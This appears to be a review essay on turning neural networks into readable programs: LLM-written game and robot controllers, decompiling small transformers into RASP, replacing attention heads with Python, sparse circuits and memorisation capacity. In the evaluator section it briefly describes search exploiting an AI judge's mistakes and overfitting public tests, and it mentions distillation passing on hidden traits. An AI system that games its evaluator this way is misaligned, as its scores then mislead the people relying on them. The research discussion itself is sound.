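A program can replace the language model that wrote it, at least for one job. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote Python programs to play 16 one-player text games, such as 2048 and blackjack. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.673 when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the games itself and 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, a much stronger model. The programs' lead over GPT-5.2-High came from three games. They did worse in five and equally well in eight. Playing with the GPT-5.2 models cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

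Zhang and colleagues report the broadest comparison with neural networks. They gave Codex, now using GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various simulated environments and asked it to write a controller for each task. The tasks included fighting battles in the video game StarCraft, navigating mazes and landing a spacecraft. The programs beat networks trained by standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. In a maze where the player has to find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach an 80 percent success rate, while DreamerV3, a neural system that learns to predict its environment, needed 400,000. Seeing the source code made little difference in StarCraft, where Codex's programs won 96 percent of their battles with it and 92 percent without it.

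Some of the networks made weak comparisons. The standard network for the key-and-door maze never succeeded, even after 10 million steps, so it was probably a poor choice for that task. Precise continuous movement seems hard to write down as rules. DreamerV3 did better than the programs at making a two-legged robot walk. In another set of tests, Codex had only recorded data to work from. Its programs averaged 59.9 on simulated running, hopping and walking, compared with 80.6 for the best network, and 17.4 on tasks for a robot hand, compared with 34.8.

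The StarCraft programs are quite readable. In one, a unit that shoots from a distance retreats when a close-range enemy comes within 2.8 map units, and shoots again once it is safe. But the programs can be brittle. Codex wrote the maze programs for a player who sees a seven-by-seven area of squares. When Zhang and colleagues reduced this to five by five, success fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 1 percent in all four mazes, because the code was written for input of a different size. Codex then revised the code once, and success returned to nearly 100 percent with no further practice. So, as Skalse hoped, some programs now beat networks at tasks people would find laborious to program, but they may need a language model to repair them.

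Other studies of control also favour programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports controllers that are competitive with reinforcement learning and much easier to interpret. In *Code to Control* (2026), the programs ran faster than the PPO network.

### How readable are the programs?

The shortest examples come from Bosio and colleagues, whose five robot controllers each have fewer than 35 lines. A small language model wrote the structure of each program, and an ordinary optimiser chose the numbers. The controllers did much better than programs whose numbers the language model chose, but Bosio and colleagues did not compare them with neural networks.

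Their program for swinging a pendulum upright is a good example of readable code. If the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program pushes it in the direction it is already moving, so it swings higher. Otherwise, the program pushes against any lean or movement to keep the pendulum balanced.

The other listings show that short code can still mislead. The program for catching a ball in a cup moves the cup sideways only if the distance between them is greater than −12.071. A distance can't be negative, so this condition is always true and has no effect. The program for a running robot is more misleading. It stores its fourth, fifth and sixth inputs in a variable called "vel", short for velocity, although its opening comment lists the first eight inputs as positions. A reviewer who trusts the names will misunderstand how the robot moves. These mistakes are easy to find in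 a 35-line program but would be much harder to find in one with 35,000 lines.

A different kind of program search can produce a proof as well as readable code. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) starts with a function's specification, written in formal logic. A conventional search tool builds the function one piece at a time, using a language model's next-token probabilities to choose which pieces to try first. The tool abandons a partial program as soon as it finds an input on which every possible completion would be wrong. For example, if the function should insert a number into a list, the tool can abandon a partial program that already returns an empty list when given an empty list, because the number will be missing.

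This method solved 30 of 32 problems. The same search without a language model solved 22. The language model alone, which was fairly small at 32 billion parameters, solved none. All 30 programs have proofs of correctness, although people had to help with 13 of them. However, each program is a single function, and somebody has to supply the specification.

The table compares the main results. In every case, the finished program runs without a language model.

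| Work | What the program replaces or competes with | Form and length | Can people read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind's scheduling rule | Part of how a data-centre scheduler makes decisions | A simple rule | Yes |
| Weng | Networks trained to play Atari games | A Python program for each game | Yes, at least for Breakout |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Standard and learned planning heuristics | A Python function for each type of problem | Yes |
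| Lou and colleagues | Language models playing text games | A Python program for each game | Yes, in principle |
| Zhang and colleagues | Networks trained for games and control | A Python program for each task | Mostly, but at least one contains a statistical model fitted to data |
| Bosio and colleagues | Robot controllers | Fewer than 35 lines each | Yes, but some names mislead |
| Egolf and Tripakis | Small hand-written functions | One function each | Yes, and each has a proof |

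### Why program search needs a good evaluator

All these tasks have a quick and exact way to check a program. A game gives a score, a simulator measures how fast the robot walked, and a planner either reaches the goal or doesn't. A search can therefore test hundreds of programs without a person judging them.

A poor evaluator can easily mislead the search. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored coding-contest programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. In one case, the public score rose while the hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar trouble with using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The scores were noisy, and the final programs improved less on the test data than the search had suggested.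 The final programs were also much more complicated than the early ones.

Designing a good evaluator also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Even if AI writes the program, people still have to work out what they want it to do.

For vision, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write the rules. Evaluation is less of a problem, because anyone with a set of labelled photographs can score an image classifier exactly. Weng's program for a first-person shooting game finds enemies by looking for certain colours, which works because the game draws them in much the same way each time. Real photographs vary far more. Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, in pure Python without a neural network.

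Open conversation is difficult for both reasons. Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players write whatever they like, including Mafia and Codenames. A computer can record who won such a game, but a program that plays it would have to handle almost any sentence. Medical advice and essays are also hard to score, because human judges are slow and often disagree. If another language model does the judging, the search will favour programs that an unreadable neural network scores highly, including any that exploit its mistakes.

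Some human behaviour is regular enough for short programs to predict, though. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write many short programs that could explain what a person or robot had done so far. They then used the programs to predict the next action, giving more weight to those that fitted best. This was up to 50 percent more accurate than the alternatives, which included neural networks trained to imitate the behaviour. In a simple grid world, the method predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. Many of the tests favoured programs because hand-written programs had produced the behaviour, but the grid-world result came from real people. The language model has to write new programs for each new person or robot, but the programs can then make predictions without it.

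LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied the wrong answers that people gave to puzzles about coloured grids. A language model made small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept only the versions that produced exactly the same wrong answer as the person. They reproduced 49 percent of the mistakes, which is impressive for edits of about three lines, but the other half remain unexplained even though the puzzles are so simple.

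### New algorithms, narrow networks and general models

Language models can write code that improves on the best human work, as AlphaEvolve's better cache rules and the record circle packings show. But these programs mostly do the same jobs as other code, so they don't reduce anyone's use of neural networks.

The Atari, StarCraft and maze programs do jobs that researchers would normally train a neural network to do. They are good evidence that AI can create an alternative that works well enough when the task is narrow and easy to score. Most of them are still laboratory demonstrations, not replacements for networks that companies relied on.

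None of these programs replaces a general model. The Python programs in *AutoHarness* perhaps come closest, because they had a higher average score than GPT-5.2-High, but each game needed a separate program. GPT-5.2-High could play all 16 games and also do unrelated tasks, such as explaining the rules of blackjack in French. Even thousands of single-game programs would not be enough, because a language model currently has to recognise which program suits a new situation and write another if none does.

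Weng's plan for robots also keeps neural networks. Small networks would handle perception, and readable rules would handle fast reactions and safety limits. A language model would keep revising the rules and periodically learn from the data they produced.

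## Can a trained transformer be turned back into a readable program?

Unlike program search, decompilation uses what is inside a trained neural network. It is the reverse compiling that Olah hoped for, and it turns the network's weights into an explicit program with the same behaviour. If it worked on large models, the program could keep what the network had learned, including things nobody knows how to write down.

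So far, researchers have turned some very small transformers, each trained on a single simple task, back into readable programs. Nobody has done this for a whole language model, though researchers have found readable substitutes for some parts.

The main test of a decompiled program is its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network does. In the simplest version, researchers compare the program's outputs with the network's on the same inputs. In stricter versions, they also remove or swap parts of the network to check that it depends on the parts the program describes.

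### A programming language shaped like a transformer

A decompiler needs a language to write in. Python is a poor match, because a transformer handles all the positions in a text at once and can't repeat a step until some condition is met. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small language called RASP, which has only operations that a transformer can carry out. A program starts with two lists, the tokens of the input and their position numbers. It builds new lists from them with three kinds of operation:

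- **Select** compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition, such as having the same token. This corresponds to an attention pattern, which determines where each position gets its information.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the selected positions. If a position selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, it gets 15.
- **Element-wise** operations change the value at each position without using any other position, as the ordinary units in a transformer do. Adding 1 to every value is an example.

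To reverse the word "hey", a program selects, for each letter, the position equally far from the other end of the word. It then aggregates the tokens at those positions, which gives "yeh".

Here is a program that finds the most frequent character in a string. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted it from a trained transformer, and the notation is slightly simplified:

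```
shares     = aggregate(all positions, token)
scores     = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

On the string "banana", the first line averages over all six positions and gets a share of 0.50 for "a", 0.33 for "n" and 0.17 for "b". The second line scores the possible answers, in this case by using each character's share as its score. The third line converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the program answers "a". It doesn't need a select operation because every position counts equally.

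Weiss and colleagues meant RASP for tasks that people already know how to program. They did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it, or in any other programming language.

### From programs to weights

A RASP program is fairly easy to turn into a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this. The compiler lists the program's operations and their dependencies, then works out which values each operation can produce. It translates each operation into a block of weights. A select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head, and an element-wise operation becomes a group of ordinary units. The compiler then arranges the blocks in layers so that each result is computed before it is used, joins the blocks and fills in the final weights.

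A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and every layer can read and add to this list. Tracr keeps the resulting network tidy by reserving separate places in the list for each variable. A program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x" needs 14 places, and anyone can look up what each one means.

Training doesn't produce such tidy networks. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the 14 numbers into six without making the network less accurate. The compressed networks dropped variables they didn't need and stored some of the others in overlapping combinations of numbers, which researchers call superposition. More troublingly, a compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but the numbers in its layers no longer matched those in the original, apparently because it encoded each item's destination differently.

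A decompiler must find unlabeled variables that share the same numbers, without knowing which of many possible codes the network uses.

Compilers have improved a lot since Tracr. Developers have compiled a working processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, and in *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story generator into a larger language model. But the story generator's 5.7 million weights came from training, and compiling them into the larger model did not make them easier to read.

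### An early decompiler

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at automatic decompilation in *Opening the AI black box*. They called it a modest first step towards the fully automatic methods that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory.

MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that can learn a task perfectly. It then records the network's memory at every step. On many tasks, these memory states fall into tight clusters, which MIPS converts into bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that give the next state and the output. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which two bits can represent. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the carry, so the resulting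 Python program adds column by column.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. It mostly failed when the memory states were too noisy to sort into clusters, or when the network stored a continuous quantity. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess each program from examples, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Language models have become much better programmers since that comparison in January 2024.

Some of MIPS's programs were correct but hard to read. One that added the last five numbers in a list used constants such as 198, −11 and 483. When the researchers simplified the network's weights first, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them. The researchers left transformers to future work.

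### Decompiling small transformers

Huang and colleagues have decompiled small GPT-2-style transformers into programs in D-RASP, a version of RASP that can take weighted averages over positions, as real transformers do. Their method first translates the entire network and then shortens the resulting program.

The main obstacle to an exact translation is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position according to how spread out they are. If the numbers x have mean m and standard deviation s, the step is roughly:

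(x − m) / s × γ + β

Training sets γ and β. The trouble is the division by s, which depends on all the numbers together, so the contributions of different variables no longer simply add up. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant γ′ can do the same job:

(x − m) × γ′ + β

They prove that if this holds exactly, some D-RASP program has the same outputs as the transformer, and they show how to calculate that program from the weights.

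The exact program is far too long to read. Each variable represents one route that information can take through the network, and the number of routes multiplies with every layer. The program starts with only two variables, the token and its position. If each layer has four attention heads, a layer that starts with v variables needs 4(v² + v) lines for the heads and 5v lines for the ordinary units, and it passes 10v variables to the next layer.

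| Layer | Variables at the start | Lines added | Variables at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 34 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,780 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 161,800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 | 20,000 |

Another 20,002 lines turn the final variables into a prediction, so a four-layer network needs 16,201,616 lines. By the same calculation, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, would need more than 10³² lines.

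The method therefore never writes out the full program. It attaches adjustable switches to the network's connections, starting with large groups of connections, and trains the switches to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to those of the original network. Huang and colleagues call this causal pruning, because a line of the program stays only if removing it would noticeably change what the network does.

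The method then tries to replace each remaining table of learned numbers with a simple operation from a library, such as "the same token" or "one position earlier". If nothing in the library fits, people have to study the table. They had to do this for a program that sorts numbers, and found that the table favours the smallest number larger than the current one.

Decompilation counts as a success if the program and the network agree on at least 90 percent of test inputs. They agree on an input only if every prediction in the answer matches. This is a reasonable standard for studying how a network works, but a company replacing the network with the program would probably want them to differ on far fewer than one input in ten, unless the program was right where they differed.

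The four-layer network in the table had learned to find the most frequent character. Pruning reduced its program from 16,201,616 lines to the three that solve "banana". The program from a one-layer network trained on the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

Some of the other programs are also quite clear. One copies a list with no repeated items, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. It labels each position with the item before it, so the 6's position is labeled 23. After outputting 23, it finds the position with that label and outputs the 6.

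Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Because aggregate produces shares, the program can't count the brackets directly. But the text always begins with exactly one start marker, so the program uses the marker's share as its unit. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times that unit.

### Longer inputs as a sign of a program

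A network can do well on inputs like those it trained on without having learned a general method. One way to check is to test it on longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers can "length-generalise", or handle longer inputs, on tasks that have short RASP programs. If so, the networks that length-generalise may contain such programs. Huang and colleagues tested the conjecture by training networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on inputs of up to 150.

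Networks for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks still worked on the longer inputs, and decompilation worked for all eight. It failed for the other three tasks, which were addition, copying a list with repeated symbols, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. The experiments also included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules. Networks for 14 of these languages handled longer inputs, and decompilation worked for nine of those 14. It failed for the three languages whose networks did not handle longer inputs.

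The connection isn't perfect even on the algorithmic tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight successful tasks, each from different random weights. For one task, they decompiled two networks even though none of the ten handled longer inputs well. For another, all ten handled longer inputs well, but only seven could be decompiled.

These failures all involved tasks that are easy to program. One of the languages contains only repetitions of "abab", and a programmer could write a checker for it in a minute. The network recognised this language perfectly at every length tested, but it relied on layer normalisation in a way that no constant could reproduce. The addition network got only half the answers right even at the lengths it trained on, so it probably contained no correct method to extract. In both cases, writing a new program would be much easier than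 decompiling the network.

Good performance doesn't guarantee a readable program either. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones. Huang and colleagues tried to decompile only what these networks did on the shorter inputs, and succeeded with three.

A program that matches a network's answers may not describe how the network produces them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six methods for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 10, some by sorting and others by counting. They made 100 transformers for each method. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so it would be hard to tell from the answers alone which method a transformer used. They point out that researchers still have no precise definition of a valid interpretation.

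This matters less for replacing a network, as in Skalse's plan, because the replacement need not work the same way. But anyone predicting what the network would do in an untested situation needs to know its method. Huang and colleagues derive each program from the network's own weights, so their programs are less vulnerable to this problem than programs that only imitate outputs. It is also encouraging that their ten networks for finding the most frequent character all gave the same program, even though pruning left seven different patterns of connections.

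Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think the model may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their copying program, for example, matches a mechanism called an induction head, which researchers have found in real language models.

### Replacing attention heads with Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to replace parts of real language models with programs. They ran four models on simple children's stories and recorded the attention patterns of every head. For each head, they gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest connections and asked it for a Python function that would predict the pattern from the text alone. They then gave it examples where its function did best and worst, and had it revise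 the function once.

The researchers produced 1,664 functions, one for each head, for about $150 in total. They then tried the functions on other heads of the same model and kept the best match for each head. The best match was rarely the function written for that head, which suggests that many of the functions describe general patterns.

Each function's score is the overlap between its predicted attention pattern and the head's real one. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one token and 0.2 to another, and the function predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or about 67 percent.

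The average overlap was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and 79 percent for a version of Llama with about 3 billion. The evidence that larger models are easier to describe is shaky, though it would be very good news if they were. The paper's appendix gives lower averages of 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama, and describes Llama's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's high-confidence matches. BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions, was the hardest to describe.

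Hayes and colleagues then put the functions into the working models, starting with the best matches. Replacing 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average across the three models other than BERT. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a 16 percent rise is like choosing between 11.6 equally likely tokens instead of 10. With 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced, the models still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

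This result is less impressive than it sounds, because deleting the same heads often did as little harm. Deleting heads gave nearly the same scores on the questions as replacing them, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that are easiest to describe put most of their attention on the first token and seem to contribute little to the model's performance. A very short function can closely match such a head without explaining much about what the model can do.

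The functions did better on perplexity. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with them raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did, at every level of replacement. Using functions from the wrong category was much worse than either, raising perplexity by more than 1,000 percent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. So at least some of the functions capture something necessary for the model's performance.

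But they replace only the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each position draws on. The network's learned weights still determine what information it takes from those tokens and what happens to that information afterwards. In GPT-2, the weights that set the attention patterns make up about a sixth of each layer's weights. Replacing the patterns in a quarter of the heads therefore makes only about 4 percent of the layers' weights unnecessary, and the rest are as hard to read as before.

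### Finding operations in larger models

Other researchers have looked for single operations inside larger models. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) had Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answer questions about small tables of people. They copied part of a model's internal state from partway through one question into the model's processing of another question about a different table.

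In the example, the first question asks for Alice's job, and the answer is "doctor". The second asks for Bob's city. After the transplant, the model answers "Lima", which is Alice's city in the second table. The copied state therefore seems to represent something like "Alice's record". It works like a pointer in an ordinary program, which stores the location of a value rather than the value itself. The transplant had this effect every time in Qwen and Gemma, and 83 percent of the time in Llama.

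Chen and colleagues also identified operations for looking up a value, adding and comparing in separate tasks, then chained them to do a new sensor-calibration task. The chain was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a reference that used the model's own internal states. This is good evidence that large models contain some reusable, program-like operations. However, the researchers describe these operations as numerical transformations of internal states, not readable code, and the chain still needs the language model to run.

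Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a stricter test of faithfulness on a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weights into simple components, only a few of which should matter for any particular text. The model should still work when they switch off any combination of the others, including the one most likely to break it. Switching off components at random is an easier test because it may miss the rare combinations that do the most damage.

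They understood some of the components well enough to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. Unlike Hayes and colleagues, they analysed the weights throughout the network. But their method produces a collection of parts, and people still have to work out how those parts interact, so it is only a step towards a program.

### Writing readable weights from the start

Another approach is to build a readable transformer without training it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write a network's weights directly in code, test the result and revise it. This is a form of program search in which the program is a neural network.

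Every network that Claude Opus 5.5 built for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, got all the new test examples right. The smallest networks that solved the practice examples perfectly had a median of only 166 parameters. Claude usually translated a known algorithm into weights. For example, it built a block of three units that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger number with their difference.

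Mehta and colleagues also used a good test of whether people could understand the networks. One session of Claude described each network in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt it from only the description and the task. The rebuilt versions of all 13 algorithmic networks also got every new example right.

The results on language were much weaker. The best network for deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that treats a positive word as negative when it follows a word such as "not". The networks for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing did worse than always giving the most common answer. Claude had no known algorithm to translate into weights for these tasks, so it had to write long lists of rules, much as people did when they built expert systems.

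## How short could a program with a large model's competence be?

When Claude built networks by hand, it needed very few weights for arithmetic and sorting, but long lists of word patterns for judging sentences. A readable replacement for a whole language model would have to handle both kinds of task. Nobody knows how long such a program would be, but measurements of how much neural networks can memorise give a rough sense of scale. Chess is a useful test case because developers wrote a very good readable program and then replaced part of it with a network.

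### Description length

Drexler wanted to minimise description length, which computer scientists measure in bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and eight bits make a byte. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could rebuild it. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, so those digits have a low Kolmogorov complexity even though they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

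*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to separate memorisation from general ability. A model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised them or worked them out. If it can do arithmetic, it doesn't need to store them.

No method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but failing to find one proves very little. The size of a trained network is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour. A replacement could be even shorter than that program, because it doesn't have to reproduce the network's mistakes.

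Short programs aren't always readable, either. Compressing a file makes it shorter but impossible to read, and anyone can use a telephone directory despite its length. Readability depends more on whether a person can find the relevant part and understand it without knowing the rest than on length.

### Procedures shrink, but facts don't

There is good evidence that general skills fit into smaller and smaller models as developers get better at training. By one estimate, known as the Densing Law, ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests.

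*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether the same is true of facts. Many of its 1,400 questions are obscure, such as the year a particular museum opened. If a reader knows only that the year was between 1500 and 2025, the answer contains about nine bits of information that reasoning can't supply. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Larger models did better, and this trend continued up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

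Facts and procedures also seem to be partly separate inside a network. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split some of the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model into components. They estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each component, on average across a broad sample of text, and removed the components with the least effect from three layers. The model kept most of its reasoning ability but lost much of what it had memorised.

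| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent for naming a company's chief executive and hardly changed for the most common kinds of fact.

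In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The network apparently relied on narrow, specialised components to add numbers, which is surprising because a program for addition is tiny. So how a network stores an ability is a poor guide to how much code the ability needs.

### Comparing 250 gigabytes with four

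In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a network can store. They trained models of different sizes on biographies of invented people, choosing birthdays, employers and home towns at random so that they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. Models that were shown each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those shown each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

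At the same rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits = 250 gigabytes

The constructability plan, in which language models would build a plainly coded AI one change at a time, allows for a program of about 100 million lines. That figure comes from imagining someone who learns a new concept every minute for 20 years, day and night. This person would learn about 10 million concepts, and each might need ten lines of code. If a line averages 40 bytes, the program comes to:

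100,000,000 × 40 bytes = 4 gigabytes

The network could therefore hold about 60 times as much as the program. Other measurements of capacity give different ratios. Morris and colleagues trained models on random bit strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8, using random labels.

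| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Compared with 4 gigabytes of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 GB | 113 times |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 GB | 63 times |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 125 GB | 31 times |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 98 GB | 25 times |

The true capacity may be higher. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks for much longer, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts that a one-layer network could memorise grew exponentially with its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). But the network also needs a list of numbers for each name, and the number of names grew with the number of facts, so this doesn't mean that every parameter can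 hold exponentially more. In any case, a weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information.

The estimate does show that 100 million lines of code could not contain everything a trillion-parameter model can memorise. Source code is repetitive, so its 4 gigabytes contain less than 4 gigabytes of information, and the real gap is probably wider than the file sizes suggest.

But capacity only limits what a model might know, and a program could do the model's work without much of that knowledge. A medical adviser doesn't need the founding dates of museums. A program can also keep its facts in a database, and 250 gigabytes fits on an ordinary laptop. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that learns to look up facts in a database while it writes. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the facts themselves,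 so it does little to make the model memorise them. The model became more accurate about facts and understood language as well as an ordinary model. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports a benefit from teaching models to search the web during their basic training, compared with models that used the same amount of computation.

A model with its facts removed is still a neural network, though. Much of what remains in it is probably regularities with a great many exceptions, such as which of two phrases sounds more natural or how a face looks in poor light, rather than neat procedures or facts that someone could enter in a table. Nobody has measured how many lines of code these regularities would take.

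Even 4 gigabytes of clear code would take one reviewer about 139 years to read, at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

### Would a smarter system export more of what it knows?

Tegmark conjectures that smarter networks can export a larger fraction of what they know as code. He argues that cats can't code, people can put a modest fraction of their knowledge into Python, and a system close to superintelligence should be very good at analysing and exporting what it knows. He doesn't propose a way to measure this fraction.

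Researchers could measure the exportable fraction with a broad, fixed set of tasks. They would record how well a model does each task itself, then ask it to write a program that does the task without a neural network. The exportable fraction would be the share of the model's performance that the programs keep. If the conjecture is right, this share will rise from one generation of models to the next. Counting bits would be a bad measure, because a model could score well by writing out millions of facts without exporting any skills.

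The choice of tasks would matter a lot, since sorting is much easier to export than judging sentences. The fraction can exceed 100 percent. In the *AutoHarness* experiment, programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash played text games better than the model did. But Gemini had improved the programs by testing them on the games, so some of their skill came from that practice rather than from what the model already knew. A fair test would have to give the model the same practice in both conditions.

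It would also have to distinguish the amount exported from the fraction exported. Suppose one model can do 100 tasks and write programs for 20 of them, and its successor can do 1,000 and write programs for 150. The successor exports far more, but the fraction has fallen from 20 percent to 15 percent.

People's experience is evidence against a strong version of the conjecture. Human intelligence has not made it easier to write down the rules for recognising a face or following a conversation in a noisy room. The difference between cats and people may also be due as much to language as to general intelligence.

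However, an AI system with access to its own weights could inspect its own neurons and run copies of itself with parts removed, which people can't do. It could also test a million drafts of a program while a person was writing one. These abilities give it an advantage only if it can make sense of the weights, and so far decompilation works only on very small transformers.

The conjecture could also be true but not very useful. If the exportable fraction rose from 5 percent to 20, Tegmark would be right about the trend, but the other 80 percent would still depend on neural networks. His plan works only if the fraction is high for the tasks that matter at a time when the network doing the exporting is still safe to use.

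### What transparency costs

Distillation trains or constructs a simpler model to imitate a larger one. If the simpler model is a decision tree or a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules tried in order, people can follow how it reaches each answer. (The imitation can also pick up hidden traits from the original, which is a problem of trust and not of length.)

These forms are easy to read when they are small, but they can be much longer than necessary. For example, a program with a loop needs about three lines to decide whether a row of 20 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A decision tree that tests one digit at a time has to check all 20 on every path, so it ends in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, branches. A huge tree may therefore mean that the task is complicated, or only that a tree is the wrong form for it.

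A more recent approach keeps the transformer but makes its connections sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. They looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do a particular task. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

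One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, and another classifies it as single or double. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as more text is added, so the researchers predicted that the model would get the nesting depth wrong for a very long list. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood a real mechanism.

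Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description." A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reports difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

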